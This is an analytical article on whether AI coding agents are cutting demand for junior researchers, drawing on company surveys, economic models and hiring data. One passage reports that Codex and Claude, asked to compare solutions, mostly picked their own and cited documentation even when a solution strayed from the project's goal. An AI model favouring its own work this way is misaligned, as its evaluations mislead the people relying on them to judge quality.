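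Tang had used BETA for years and already knew what correct output looked like. Both programs already existed, so the agent's versions could be compared with the originals. A programmer who writes a package from scratch has no such reference. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a report on scientists who use agents to modernise research software, adds that long-term stewardship of the programs remains essential. Somebody has to answer users' questions and fix the package when other software changes, and this can be a large part of a research programmer's job.

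### What checking costs

The computing is cheap. An attempt at a whole biology study in BixBench3 cost $43 on average and $525 at most. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of start-to-finish physics research tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and about $27 per task. Hundreds of such runs would cost far less than a PhD student's annual stipend.

The larger demand is on the time of somebody who can recognise a wrong answer. Schwartz spent about 50 to 60 hours overseeing Claude, across 270 sessions. A professor who meets a student for an hour a week would spend roughly as long over a year. In that project, AI saved the student's labour and compressed the supervision into two weeks, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the hours of supervision much.

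Using a second AI system to check the first has had mixed results. Schwartz asked GPT and Gemini to review Claude's calculations, and the models caught each other's errors, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms. Gusev had less success asking Codex and Claude which of two solutions was better. Codex chose its own for seven of the nine projects and Claude chose its own for eight, so they disagreed on at least six. They gave reasons such as better documentation, even when a solution had strayed from the project's goal.

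Running the same agent several times is another easy check. It would be useful for the microscope-image tasks in *BIABench* (2026), where scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents. If three runs give three different cell counts, at least two are wrong. But *BIABench* found no way to tell which run was correct without knowing the answer, because neither the time spent nor a score for the agent's procedure was a reliable guide. In OmicsBench, repeated runs of the same task got similar scores, so an agent could easily make much the same mistake each time.

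Some checks need little expertise once a specialist has written them down. Yu and colleagues have the user list requirements before the agent starts, such as a minimum data set size and the components the program must contain, and software then tests whether the agent met them. A similar rule could have stopped Tang's script if too few genes matched. But people often think of such a rule only after making the mistake themselves. Tang recalls mixing up two systems for numbering positions in DNA more times than he could count.

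By late 2026, agents can do much of the routine technical work that groups give to junior researchers. They write scripts, fit a specified model, draw charts, update old software and adapt a published calculation to a new case, often in minutes. They are much less reliable at processing a large raw data set over many steps. Zhao's claim is therefore believable for well-defined modelling tasks, but not for everything an entry-level scientist does.

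How much a group saves depends on who used to find the mistakes. A PI who always checked a student's code line by line can check an agent's code instead, and loses little. In many groups, though, only the student knew the data well enough to notice that a zero was a missing value. If the PI replaces that student with an agent, somebody else has to learn the data, or the group will publish errors that the student would have caught.

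## How much of this work have researchers handed to AI?

Coding agents can change hiring only in research groups that use them or expect to soon, so if few groups had tried them by early 2026, AI can't have reduced demand for coders and analysts very far across science, however well the agents performed. Three companies that sell AI studied scientists' use of it in 2026. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Google published a study in September that combined 15 million interactions with a survey of more than 600 scientists, and OpenAI published an analysis of messages from 1,819 scientists in November. Most of Anthropic's respondents had tried AI, usually for code, but only a fifth regularly used a coding agent.

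### Trying AI and relying on it

infoDOCKET's *How Are Researchers Using AI?* (2025) summarised an earlier survey by the publisher Wiley, in which 45% of 1,043 researchers had used AI to help with their research. The most common uses were translating, proofreading and editing manuscripts, which groups don't hire programmers to do.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives higher figures from late February and March 2026, just after Nature published its article. Asked whether they had ever used generative AI to help with their research, 81% of respondents said yes, but only 20% said they used a coding assistant such as Claude Code or Codex more than once a week.

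The two questions set very different standards. The 81% would include somebody who once asked ChatGPT to explain an error message, while somebody who used Claude Code every Monday would not count towards the 20%. Anthropic also asked only about agents that run from the command line, a window where the user types instructions to the computer, so it missed people who used agents only through desktop apps.

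Anthropic's recruitment method probably raised both figures. It emailed quantitative social scientists about a study that offered access to Claude Max, a paid subscription, so people who were curious about AI had more reason to reply. The respondents resembled an earlier group who received a more general invitation, but that group had also chosen to answer.

In economics, 39% of respondents used agents regularly, compared with 25% in political science, 6% in both public health and communication, and 4% in education. The figures for public health, communication and education are rough because fewer people in those fields responded. If AI has reduced demand for research assistants anywhere in the social sciences, it is most likely in economics, because economists use agents most and their pre-docs spend much of their time coding.

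Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names. Anthropic found a similar gap within the same disciplines and career stages. The gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so it doesn't arise simply because fewer women had tried AI. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents.

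Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, but tenured professors did so at less than half that rate. This matters for Nature's claim because professors do much of the hiring, and few of them could have known from their own regular use whether an agent would replace a student. They could still have learned it from a student who used one, and a professor who sees one student finish the work of two may not recruit a second.

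The survey covered social scientists, but only one of Nature's eight known interviewees, Korinek, is a social scientist. Computational biologists may have adopted agents much faster than sociologists. The figures are also nine months old, and Anthropic collected them only about two months after discussion of Claude Code surged in late December 2025, so more social scientists probably use agents now.

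### Code or prose?

Respondents to Anthropic's survey used AI mainly to write code for analysing data. About two-thirds of all respondents had done this, including 97% of those who used agents and 77% of other AI users. Most of them didn't regularly use an agent, so they generally still had to run the code themselves. Fewer used AI to draft text, with 54% of agent users and 30% of other AI users doing so, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents*.

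OpenAI's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives the shares as 27.7% for reading and learning and 26.9% for writing and communication. Coding, data analysis and all other research tasks made up the remaining 45%.

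Around the time of the Nature interviews, roughly 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, according to OpenAI's January report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). Most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026).

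Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic counted people, while OpenAI counted messages. Suppose a biologist sends ChatGPT 90 messages about papers and drafts, and 10 about code. Anthropic's survey would count the biologist as someone who uses AI to code. In OpenAI's analysis, code would be only 10% of the biologist's use.

The number of messages is also a bad measure of how much work people hand over. A scientist might send ten messages to polish one paragraph, but a single message to an agent can start an analysis that runs for an hour. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (roughly, "What do scientists do with AI?"; Zhidongxi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data included messages to its agent, Codex. But each company has data only on its own products. A scientist who drafts papers in ChatGPT and analyses data in Claude Code would appear in OpenAI's data as someone who uses AI mostly for writing.

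Google's study is broader because it covers specialised scientific models as well as general ones. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists used Gemini, Google's general-purpose system, for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They used specialised models to generate data or make predictions, such as the structure of a protein. The scientists in the survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so counting only coding agents would miss much of the AI use in some labs.

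Codreanu and colleagues started with 15 million Gemini interactions, which included conversations and automated requests of every kind. They used software to remove those that were educational or unrelated to work. They then kept only the interactions tied to occupations where research is concentrated, and picked out the scientific work among them. The educational filter could have removed some messages from PhD students, who often learn a method and apply it right away.

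Scientists asked ChatGPT to carry out research from start to finish without help in only 0.4% of messages in OpenAI's study, EconoTimes reports. This would make sense if they had noticed that agents were better at short tasks than at whole studies.

A second Anthropic study, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), found more direct evidence that people choose tasks this way. It covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used Claude most where AI already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). About 38% of the sessions took place in Claude Code, but that percentage is a poor measure of how many scientists use agents, because one scientist can run hundreds of sessions.

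### How much time AI saves

Nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used AI every day, and on average they reported saving just under seven hours a week. A group of six would save about 42 hours at that rate, roughly one full-time researcher's work, but the PI wouldn't necessarily employ one person fewer.

OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists in its programme. They estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged across eight kinds of research activity. The estimate was highest for research software and code, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research management, at 1.35 times, according to Zhidongxi.

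OpenAI's and Google's results are consistent if OpenAI's figure describes only the work that scientists do with AI. Eight hours of such work would take about 15 hours without AI, a saving of seven. If the figure described all their work, OpenAI's respondents would have saved far more time than Google's, because somebody who works 40 hours and saves seven would need 47 hours to do the same work without AI, which is only about 1.2 times as long.

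Both figures are guesses by the people who use the tools. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse. Xu (2026) reports this in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (roughly, "580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI"), a summary of Nature's news story about the OpenAI study.

The coding estimate also depends on who would otherwise have written the code. A biologist with no training might need a day for a script that a research programmer could write in an hour. If AI lets the biologist finish in two hours, it saves most of a day, but the programmer would still have been faster. The figure of 2.83 therefore doesn't measure how many programmers one person with AI replaces.

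OpenAI could have run a better test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave out places in its summer pilot by lottery. The applicants who won should therefore have resembled those who lost, and comparing the two groups' output would have shown the effect of access to ChatGPT Pro, although some of the losers may have paid for AI themselves. The estimate of 1.9 did not come from such a comparison, and OpenAI has since replaced the lottery with a first-come, first-served system.

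*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the AI companies, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Among the workers, 55% didn't use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Scientists in Google's survey therefore seem to save much more time than most American workers.

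The time scientists save may be just as uneven. An average of seven hours could mean that nearly everybody saves about seven, or that a quarter save 20 and the rest save fewer than three. In the second case, a few groups would have good reason to rethink whom they hire, while most would barely notice the change. Nature's interviewees could easily have come from those few groups.

### What happens to the saved hours

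The scientists in Google's survey mostly put the time they saved back into research. That could mean running more experiments, reading more papers, or doing analysis that a principal investigator would once have given to an assistant. Only the analysis would directly replace someone else's work.

Anthropic asked about output over the previous six months, but not about time saved. People who used coding agents started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers (drafts shared before journal publication) than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They also submitted more grant proposals, but not more new papers to journals.

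This could have several explanations. Papers take a long time to finish, and most of these researchers had probably not used agents for long. Agents may also help more with starting a project than with the last revisions before submission. Or early adopters may already have been more productive, in which case agents may have added little. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate these explanations.

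Faster analysis can also create a queue at the next stage. The scientists in Google's survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. Suppose a group's analyst used to suggest four candidate drug targets a month, and its wet lab (where people handle physical samples) could test four. If AI raises the number of candidates to ten, six more join the queue every month, and 72 are waiting after a year.

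Such a group would gain almost nothing from another analyst but a lot from another experimenter. Nature's interviewees similarly thought that AI threatened hands-on experimenters less. The survey also found a tendency toward safer research questions.

### Checking

Checking AI's output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Scientists in Google's survey reported spending substantial time on it. In OpenAI's survey, the most common complaint was the time needed to check and correct output, cited by 45.4% of respondents.

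OpenAI also measured how often scientists followed up on ChatGPT's answers. It counted a follow-up when a scientist's next research message in the same conversation, sent within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The average scientist followed up on 31.8% of requests. Zhidongxi gives the rate as 34% for research software and 38% for writing. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more expertise.

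Follow-up messages are an imperfect measure of how often scientists checked the code, so they may have checked more or less than a third of it. Someone who runs a script, notices a wrong number and corrects it by hand sends no follow-up. A request for a different colour in a chart might count as a follow-up even if the scientist checked nothing. The measure also misses errors that nobody notices, like the false zeros in Tang's tumour data.

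Some messages may also be in the wrong category. To protect privacy, OpenAI used software to sort the messages without anyone reading them, so, as Xu notes, nobody could check the sorting by hand. The software might easily put a question about a regression under data analysis when it belonged under coding. Such mistakes may not matter much here, because the follow-up rates were the same for research software and for analysing evidence and theory.

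### The samples, and the missing question about hiring

Like Nature, the companies mostly studied people who were already interested in AI. Anthropic's respondents had replied to an offer of Claude Max. OpenAI's participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT Pro, and those it surveyed had also agreed to answer questions about AI. Google's usage records cover only people who use its AI. None of the companies can therefore say what share of all scientists have handed their coding to AI.

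The companies' studies have some advantages over Nature's interviews. Anthropic asked more than a thousand people the same questions, so its percentages have a clear meaning, at least for that group. About 30% of its respondents were doctoral students, whereas Nature's known interviewees are all faculty members. The 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's study worked in biology, chemistry, computer science, engineering and other natural and mathematical sciences, so they are closer by field to Nature's interviewees than Anthropic's respondents are.

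All three companies benefit if scientists believe that AI is popular and saves a lot of time, so their estimates of hours saved deserve the most suspicion and their less flattering results deserve more trust. Anthropic had nothing to gain by reporting that four-fifths of a sympathetic sample did not regularly use coding agents. That result is also the most informative about Nature's claim. If regular use was that low among people who wanted a free Claude subscription, agents had probably not replaced much junior work across the social sciences by March 2026, though they may have in parts of economics.

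Anthropic's survey results include no question about hiring or team size, and neither is among the main findings of the Google and OpenAI studies. This is a serious gap, because the companies could have asked hundreds of scientists whether they had left a post unfilled.

OpenAI asked scientists what limited their work and let them choose up to three answers. Among the answers EconoTimes reported, the most common was limited time or staffing (51.8%), ahead of limited funding (43.8%). Because time and staffing were a single option, some of these scientists may have wanted more staff and others only more time. But all of them already had free access to some of the best AI available, and more than half still had more research to do than they had the people or hours for.

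## Does cheaper coding mean fewer people are hired?

If AI reduces the hours of junior work each project needs, a research group can employ fewer people or do more projects. Total junior hours are the number of projects multiplied by the junior hours per project. If AI cuts the hours per project by a share *a*, the number of projects must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep the total the same. A 20% cut requires 25% more projects, and a 50% cut requires twice as many.

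### An invented example

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of junior work at $40 an hour, plus $10,000 for other costs such as data and travel. The total is $50,000, so a group with a budget of $500,000 can do 10 projects, which take 10,000 junior hours. Now suppose a coding agent costs $1,000 per project and saves 300 junior hours on each, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. Each project then takes 700 junior hours and costs $39,000.

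If the group spends its whole budget on projects, it can do about 12.8 instead of 10, and junior hours fall by about 10%. If the PI has no more good ideas, or no time to supervise more work, the group stays at 10 projects and junior hours fall by 30%. The PI could then spend the remaining $110,000 on an experimenter, or on junior staff to make the same 10 projects more thorough.

| What the group does | Budget spent | Projects | Junior hours | Change in hours |
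|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | $500,000 | 10 | 10,000 | – |
| Uses AI and adds projects | $500,000 | 12.8 | 8,970 | −10% |
| Uses AI and makes the same projects more thorough | $500,000 | 10 | 9,750 | −2.5% |
| Uses AI and changes nothing else | $390,000 | 10 | 7,000 | −30% |
| Uses AI and wins a larger budget | $557,000 | 14.3 | 10,000 | 0% |

Junior hours fall in every case where the budget stays at $500,000. The group has to pay for AI, and every extra project adds $10,000 in other costs, so less is left for wages. One group can win a larger budget by publishing more, but if funders have a fixed amount to award, other groups lose what it gains.

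### The price of AI

In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists Messing and Tucker argue that at current prices AI agents will be much cheaper than undergraduate and graduate research assistants for many tasks, including literature searches, code review, charts and statistical analysis. They warn that AI prices may rise, because investors are covering the AI companies' losses.

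In the invented example, AI replaces $12,000 of labour for $1,000. The price of AI would have to rise more than twelvefold before the PI could save money by going back to assistants, so a moderate increase wouldn't restore the assistants' lost hours.

Messing and Tucker also think that AI could help scholars who have little research money. Fourie, an economist, cites a study by Jiang and Wang which found that AI narrowed the productivity gap in economics between researchers with and without assistants. Researchers who could never afford an assistant replace nobody when they use an AI agent, but they may stop asking funders for money to hire an assistant.

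### If budgets can grow

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory that can spend more when its costs fall. In the model, cheaper work makes more projects worth doing, but people do a smaller share of the tasks in each one.

With Fourie's benchmark values, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If it takes over 30% of the tasks, the cost of a given amount of work falls by 27%, the lab does about 2.2 times as much work, and it needs about 54% more staff. In the invented example, a saving of 30% reduced junior hours instead, because the group has a fixed budget, while Fourie's lab raises its spending by about 60%.

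If AI could eventually do all of the lab's work, the staff grows as AI improves until AI does about 93% of the tasks, and then shrinks. At the peak, the lab would employ about 6.5 times as many people as before AI, not counting the leader, and spend nearly 15 times as much. A funder seems unlikely to pay for that. If people must always do at least 7.4% of the tasks, such as handling samples, the staff never shrinks.

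Fourie expects team size to peak around mid-2028 in fields such as number theory and theoretical computer science, assuming that researchers eventually hand over every task that AI can do. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of those tasks, team size peaks in only about half of Fourie's simulations.

Fourie's model probably fits a company better than a university group. A drug company can expand its analysis whenever the extra work pays for itself, but a principal investigator on a three-year grant usually has to wait for the next grant application.

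### Are there enough good ideas?

The economist Arin Dube thinks that money for assistants was never the main constraint on economics. *Arin Dube Thread* (Dube, 2026), a summary of posts from March 2026, argues that language models can replace good research assistants but cannot supply the good ideas that economists lack. Dube's evidence was that AI had not raised either the number of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large US research network, or the number of submissions to top economics journals above its earlier trend.

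Dube borrows a distinction from another economist, Chad Jones, between easy tasks such as cleaning data and hard ones such as finding a good idea. Suppose the easy tasks take a third of the time an economist spends on a paper. Even if AI did them instantly, the economist could write at most 50% more papers, because everything else would take as long as before.

Dube was explaining why AI had not increased output, but the argument is worrying for assistants because it implies that AI could greatly reduce their work even if the number of economics papers stays the same. If a shortage of ideas keeps the group in the example at 10 projects, junior hours fall by 30% instead of 10%, unless the PI makes those projects more thorough.

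People who replied to Dube pointed out that preprints had increased on SSRN and arXiv, two less selective websites where researchers post drafts. Megan Stevenson added that capable agents had existed for only about three months. Dube agreed that it was early, but thought people were too ready to believe that crossing a new threshold had just changed everything.

NBER's output may have risen since then. Fourie's sample of economics working papers from 24 series, collected for *AI and the research assistant* (2026), includes 724 NBER papers with usable acknowledgements from the first half of 2026, up 19% from 610 a year earlier. Some of this rise could be due to Fourie excluding papers with signs of later revision, since authors have had less time to revise newer papers. Even if the whole rise is real, it would offset a saving of only about 16% in junior hours per paper.

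Estimates for individual users of AI are higher. Messing and Tucker cite a study in Science that found a 36% rise in productivity among authors who used language models to help them write. A rise of that size would offset a saving of about 26%. The study ended in July 2024, before coding agents were common. ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026) also describes gains, which were larger for early-career researchers and in technical fields such as economics.

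AI seems to be worse at coming up with research ideas than at carrying them out. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers that AI systems had produced on their own with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. AI models scored each idea from a short summary and then scored the execution from the full paper. Ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap in quality. Li found no significant gap in robustness checks, a task often given to research assistants that involves rerunning an analysis under different assumptions.

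Leading journals choose papers partly for their ideas, so Li's comparison probably exaggerates the gap between AI and a typical economist. Still, only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution, so a PI who has run out of ideas can't yet rely on AI to supply many more good ones.

AI can also help a PI find good ideas by making bad ones faster to rule out. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, writing as paulgp (2026) in *Research in the Time of AI*, agrees that good questions are now the bottleneck, but says that economists can often get from an idea to data in an afternoon instead of a week or more. If one idea in ten survives a first look at the data, a PI who tests 20 a year instead of 10 will find two good projects instead of one. But the agent does most of the testing, so the PI needs more of junior researchers' time only when an idea becomes a full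 project.

### More thorough projects

A group can also use the saved hours to do more within each project, and Fourie's working papers contain some evidence of this. Economists often thank their research assistants by name, so Fourie counted the names and compared papers by the same economist from 2023 onwards. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more assistants than the economist's other papers, compared with an average of 0.83 assistants for papers without a disclosure. Papers with a disclosure were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices, where economists put extra checks and notes on their data.

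The difference in credited assistants came entirely from papers that reported using AI for research tasks such as coding or data work. Papers that disclosed AI only for writing credited no more assistants than the same economist's other papers, although there were just 68 of them. This suggests the pattern is not just a result of scrupulous authors both thanking every assistant and disclosing every use of AI, which could happen even if AI had no effect on staffing.

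These results make it less likely that economists who use AI for coding are doing without assistants, but they are poor evidence of total hours worked. As Fourie notes, an assistant who once spent a year on one paper might now do shorter tasks for three, and would then appear in the acknowledgements of three papers for the same year's work. Economists may also use both AI and extra assistants on their most ambitious projects. The statistical evidence comes mostly from the equivalent of three or four of the 24 series.

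Competition between economists could make papers longer. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, notes that the average length of papers in top economics journals nearly tripled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while authors faced growing demands for revisions and extra checks. Wang expects AI to speed this up, because once everybody can add a hundred robustness checks, referees will expect them. The extra work would restore junior researchers' hours only if people did some of it, and an AI agent can run many of the checks itself.

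### A model of the market for pre-docs

Wang uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do, to study research assistants who hope to enter a PhD programme. PIs hire the assistants, and admissions committees at top universities try to choose the most able. Wang treats the committees as a single player. Only the assistants know how able they are and how hard they work.

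Wang assumes that some PIs want as many papers as possible and value the tenth as much as the first, while others want a few outstanding papers, so each additional one matters less to them.

Each paper requires routine tasks, such as cleaning data, and novel tasks, such as interpreting an ambiguous result. AI can take over some of the routine tasks, which Wang calls automation. It can also make people, especially able people, more likely to succeed at the tasks they still do, which Wang calls augmentation. And it can help less able assistants do good work, which Wang calls levelling.

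The game has three stages:

1. Each PI decides how much to invest in AI and how many assistants to hire.
2. The assistants work for a low wage and the prospect of a strong recommendation letter.
3. The committees fill a fixed number of PhD places, so a strong letter is worth less when more applicants have one.

A PI keeps hiring until another assistant would add no more value than their wage. In Wang's model, automation lowers an assistant's value by leaving them fewer tasks to contribute to, while augmentation raises it. Whether AI reduces or increases demand for assistants therefore depends on which effect is stronger. Levelling could push demand either way.

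The claim about automation depends on a doubtful assumption in the November 2025 version, which in effect treats the work done by AI as contributing nothing to a paper. (Fourie cites a later version, from the journal Research Policy.) Wang calculates the expected number of papers by multiplying the number of assistants, the chance of success and the share of tasks that AI has not taken over. If the chance of success is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 papers for one assistant without automation, but only 0.35 when AI takes over 30% of the tasks.

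In a real group, AI also does some of the work on each paper. An assistant with 30% less to do per paper could work on up to 43% more papers in the same time, which would make the assistant more valuable to a PI with plenty of ideas. As in the invented example, whether automation reduces demand for assistants then depends on how many more projects the PI wants and can pay for.

Wang also concludes that PIs who want a few outstanding papers need less augmentation before AI leads them to hire more, but the proof treats a negative term as positive. With the sign corrected and the wage held fixed, AI starts to increase hiring at the same level of augmentation for both kinds of PI.

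Wang expects automation to reduce hiring most among PIs who want many papers. Wang is probably right that a PI's goals affect hiring, but the effect may be the opposite. In the invented example, a PI who wants many papers adds projects and cuts junior hours by 10%, while a PI who is content with 10 projects and does no extra work on them cuts hours by 30%.

### AI now or a student later

In the Science essay *Why I may 'hire' AI instead of a graduate student*, Ariel Rosenfeld calls students invaluable in the long run but says that "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". This reason for choosing AI has little to do with the number of projects. A blog post, *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge*, quotes the passage and objects that the same reasoning would have made the young Rosenfeld look like a bad investment. The post blames the way universities judge scientists,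 which rewards papers more than mentoring.

Another invented example shows how much the PI's deadline matters. A student costs $50,000 a year in pay and supervision, and does work worth $20,000 in the first year, $50,000 in the second and $110,000 in the third. The PI gains $30,000 over three years, but a PI who faces a tenure decision after two years has lost $30,000 by then.

In *Two regrettable rules for junior scholars*, Fletcher advises academics who do not yet have tenure. They need fast and predictable help, and Fletcher says AI is now a serious alternative to a student hired mainly to carry out tasks. Fletcher also suggests hiring hourly assistants only to reproduce results that AI has already found. This would create some new junior work and could catch errors the AI missed, but reproducing a promising result probably takes far fewer hours than a whole project.

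### Who pays to train the next scientists?

AI can make the student in this example a bad investment even over the full three years. If an agent can do $40,000 of the student's simpler work for almost nothing, hiring the student adds $140,000 of work but costs $150,000. The PI would lose $10,000, so using AI alone makes sense.

Suppose that three years of training make the student worth $100,000 more to later employers. Hiring the student would then bring a net benefit of $90,000, but the PI would still refuse, because the $100,000 goes to the student and to other groups. If most PIs in a field make the same decision, they will all later struggle to find trained postdocs and colleagues. Claus Wilke could therefore be right about both the cheaper output and the later shortage.

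Companies have a similar problem, which the economist Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that a firm won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. The usual solution is for junior people to do useful work in return for training. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, described the bargain to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a master training an apprentice, who in return accepts less than the work is worth.

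In principle, the student could make the hire worthwhile again by accepting $10,000 less over the three years. But universities often set minimum stipends, and many students could not live on less.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when such a bargain can survive. They divide the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, careers are at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, further progress in AI could cause training to collapse.

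For instance, a trained analyst might produce 100 units of work a month and a novice 25, a ratio of 4. If AI improves until a novice has to produce 50 units to be worth employing, the ratio falls to 2. If AI also helps the trained analyst produce 150, the ratio is 3, which is back above *e*. Whether better AI threatens training therefore depends on how much it helps experts.

The problem is smaller when somebody other than the PI pays for the training. A student on a fellowship, for example, mainly takes up the PI's time. Many PhD graduates also leave academic research, so a field could train somewhat fewer people and still fill its senior posts. But each PI decides separately whether to take on a student, and none can know which first-year students would be leading groups 15 years later.

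## Do employment figures show a fall?

US research universities offered 15% fewer PhD places for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, but their association blames federal funding, not AI. The latest official count of US postdocs, from autumn 2024, was a record high. In the wider US economy, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations where AI could do most of the work, though economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

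### PhD places

The 15% figure covers 55 members of the Association of American Universities (AAU), a group of leading research universities. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that applications from international students fell by 21% while those from US students rose by 3%. Universities also made fewer offers to US students, so a shortage of applicants can't explain the whole fall.

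Miller and Smith argue that money was the main reason. Since early 2025, US federal agencies have cancelled existing research grants and awarded new ones more slowly. A PhD takes five or six years, so a university that can't predict its grants takes a risk with every student it admits. Some universities now let departments admit only the PhD students they already have the money to support.

This is plausible, but Miller and Smith work on policy and government relations for the AAU, whose members depend on federal grants. They don't consider whether AI played a part. They also don't show that the universities that lost the most grants made the largest cuts, which would be much better evidence.

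The cuts vary between universities. The University of Arizona made 1% more offers than the year before, according to its *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*. Princeton reduced offers in all but four programmes, which had all started in the previous three years, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton's Graduate School Will Extend Fewer Offers to Applicants*. These include bioengineering and materials science, which involve a lot of laboratory work. But Princeton didn't exempt older laboratory subjects such as chemistry, so it was probably protecting new programmes rather than work that AI can't do.

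In *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, Mulvey and Owens (2026) report that the number of first-year physics graduate students fell by 270 (8%) in autumn 2025, the largest drop since 1994 apart from the pandemic. For autumn 2026, 55% of the 81 departments surveyed made fewer offers to international students, while about as many increased offers to US students as reduced them. A coding agent can replace a US student's work as easily as an international student's, so this pattern points to visas and funding more than to AI.

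One department head explained that a 10% cut in the teaching budget meant a 10% smaller graduate programme. AI was not among the main themes of the department heads' comments, although a department head may not know that a particular PI has decided to take one fewer student. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) also found fewer international applications and offers for autumn 2026, at both master's and doctoral levels.

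The total number of PhD students will fall much more slowly than the number of offers. If a department has 20 students in each of five years and admits 17 next year, its total falls from 100 to 97. Most research groups will therefore have nearly as many students as before for a year or two, whatever the cause of the cuts.

### Postdocs, assistants and programmers

The number of US postdocs in science, engineering and health rose by 6.1% between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. Doctoral enrolment also reached a record. No newer official count is available, and this one was taken before the grant cuts and before coding agents were common, so it can't be used to confirm or refute what researchers told Nature about early 2026.

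Ginther and Rosenbloom (2026), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, suggest that the United States may have reached "peak postdoc", citing recent declines in numbers, tighter immigration policy and higher pay. The 2024 record doesn't fit the declines, but the forecast could still prove right because 58% of postdocs hold temporary visas.

The official survey also counts researchers with doctorates who are neither postdocs nor faculty, a group that probably includes some research programmers. Their number rose by 800 in the year to autumn 2024, but clinical medicine added 820, so the total for all other fields fell slightly.

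The survey leaves out research programmers without a doctorate. There also appears to be no national count of research assistants and no reliable count of bioinformatics vacancies. This gap is serious because these people are among those whose work AI is most likely to replace.

The nearest available vacancy figures come from BioSpace, a job website for the drug and biotechnology industry. Its *2025 Q4 Job Market Report* found 14% fewer adverts of all kinds in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. But adverts for science and research jobs rose 14% from the third quarter to the fourth. They rose again slightly in January 2026, and a recruiter told BioSpace that most were for junior roles such as research associates, first-level scientists and postdocs. These figures combine data analysts with people who work in a wet lab, so a rise in one group could offset a fall in the other.

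### Professors

Economics has unusually good data on academic hiring, though only for people who have finished a PhD. Cawley, Perlman and colleagues surveyed department heads in September and October 2025 (*Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments*, 2025). Of 239 economics departments, 29.7% had frozen faculty hiring, and more than half of the freezes had begun that year. Departments expected to hire an average of 0.52 assistant professors, down 36% from 0.81 two years earlier. Only about a third of the department heads contacted gave any response, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

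Adverts for full-time academic posts for economists in the United States also fell, halving between 2019 and 2025, according to a Financial Times column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Soumaya Keynes on the bleak labor market for economists* (2026). They fell by 33% in the latest year, and adverts for federal government posts fell by 71%, according to figures from the economist John List in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025).

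The slump began before the funding cuts. Marginal Revolution's *The evolution of the economics job market* (2025) describes a sudden dip in 2023, which seemed puzzling at the time because the wider job market was healthy. By 2024, economics openings were 16% below their 2015–19 average. The American Political Science Association's *2026 6-Month APSA eJobs Report* (2026) found that political science adverts also fell again in the first half of 2026, mostly because there were fewer posts that can't lead to tenure.

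AI probably explains little of the fall in professors' jobs, because professors also teach and run projects, so they are a useful comparison for junior staff. If economics departments turned out to have cut research assistants by a third since 2023, the similar fall in professors' jobs would be a reason to suspect tight budgets rather than AI. Tight budgets would be a less likely explanation if departments had cut research assistants by two-thirds.

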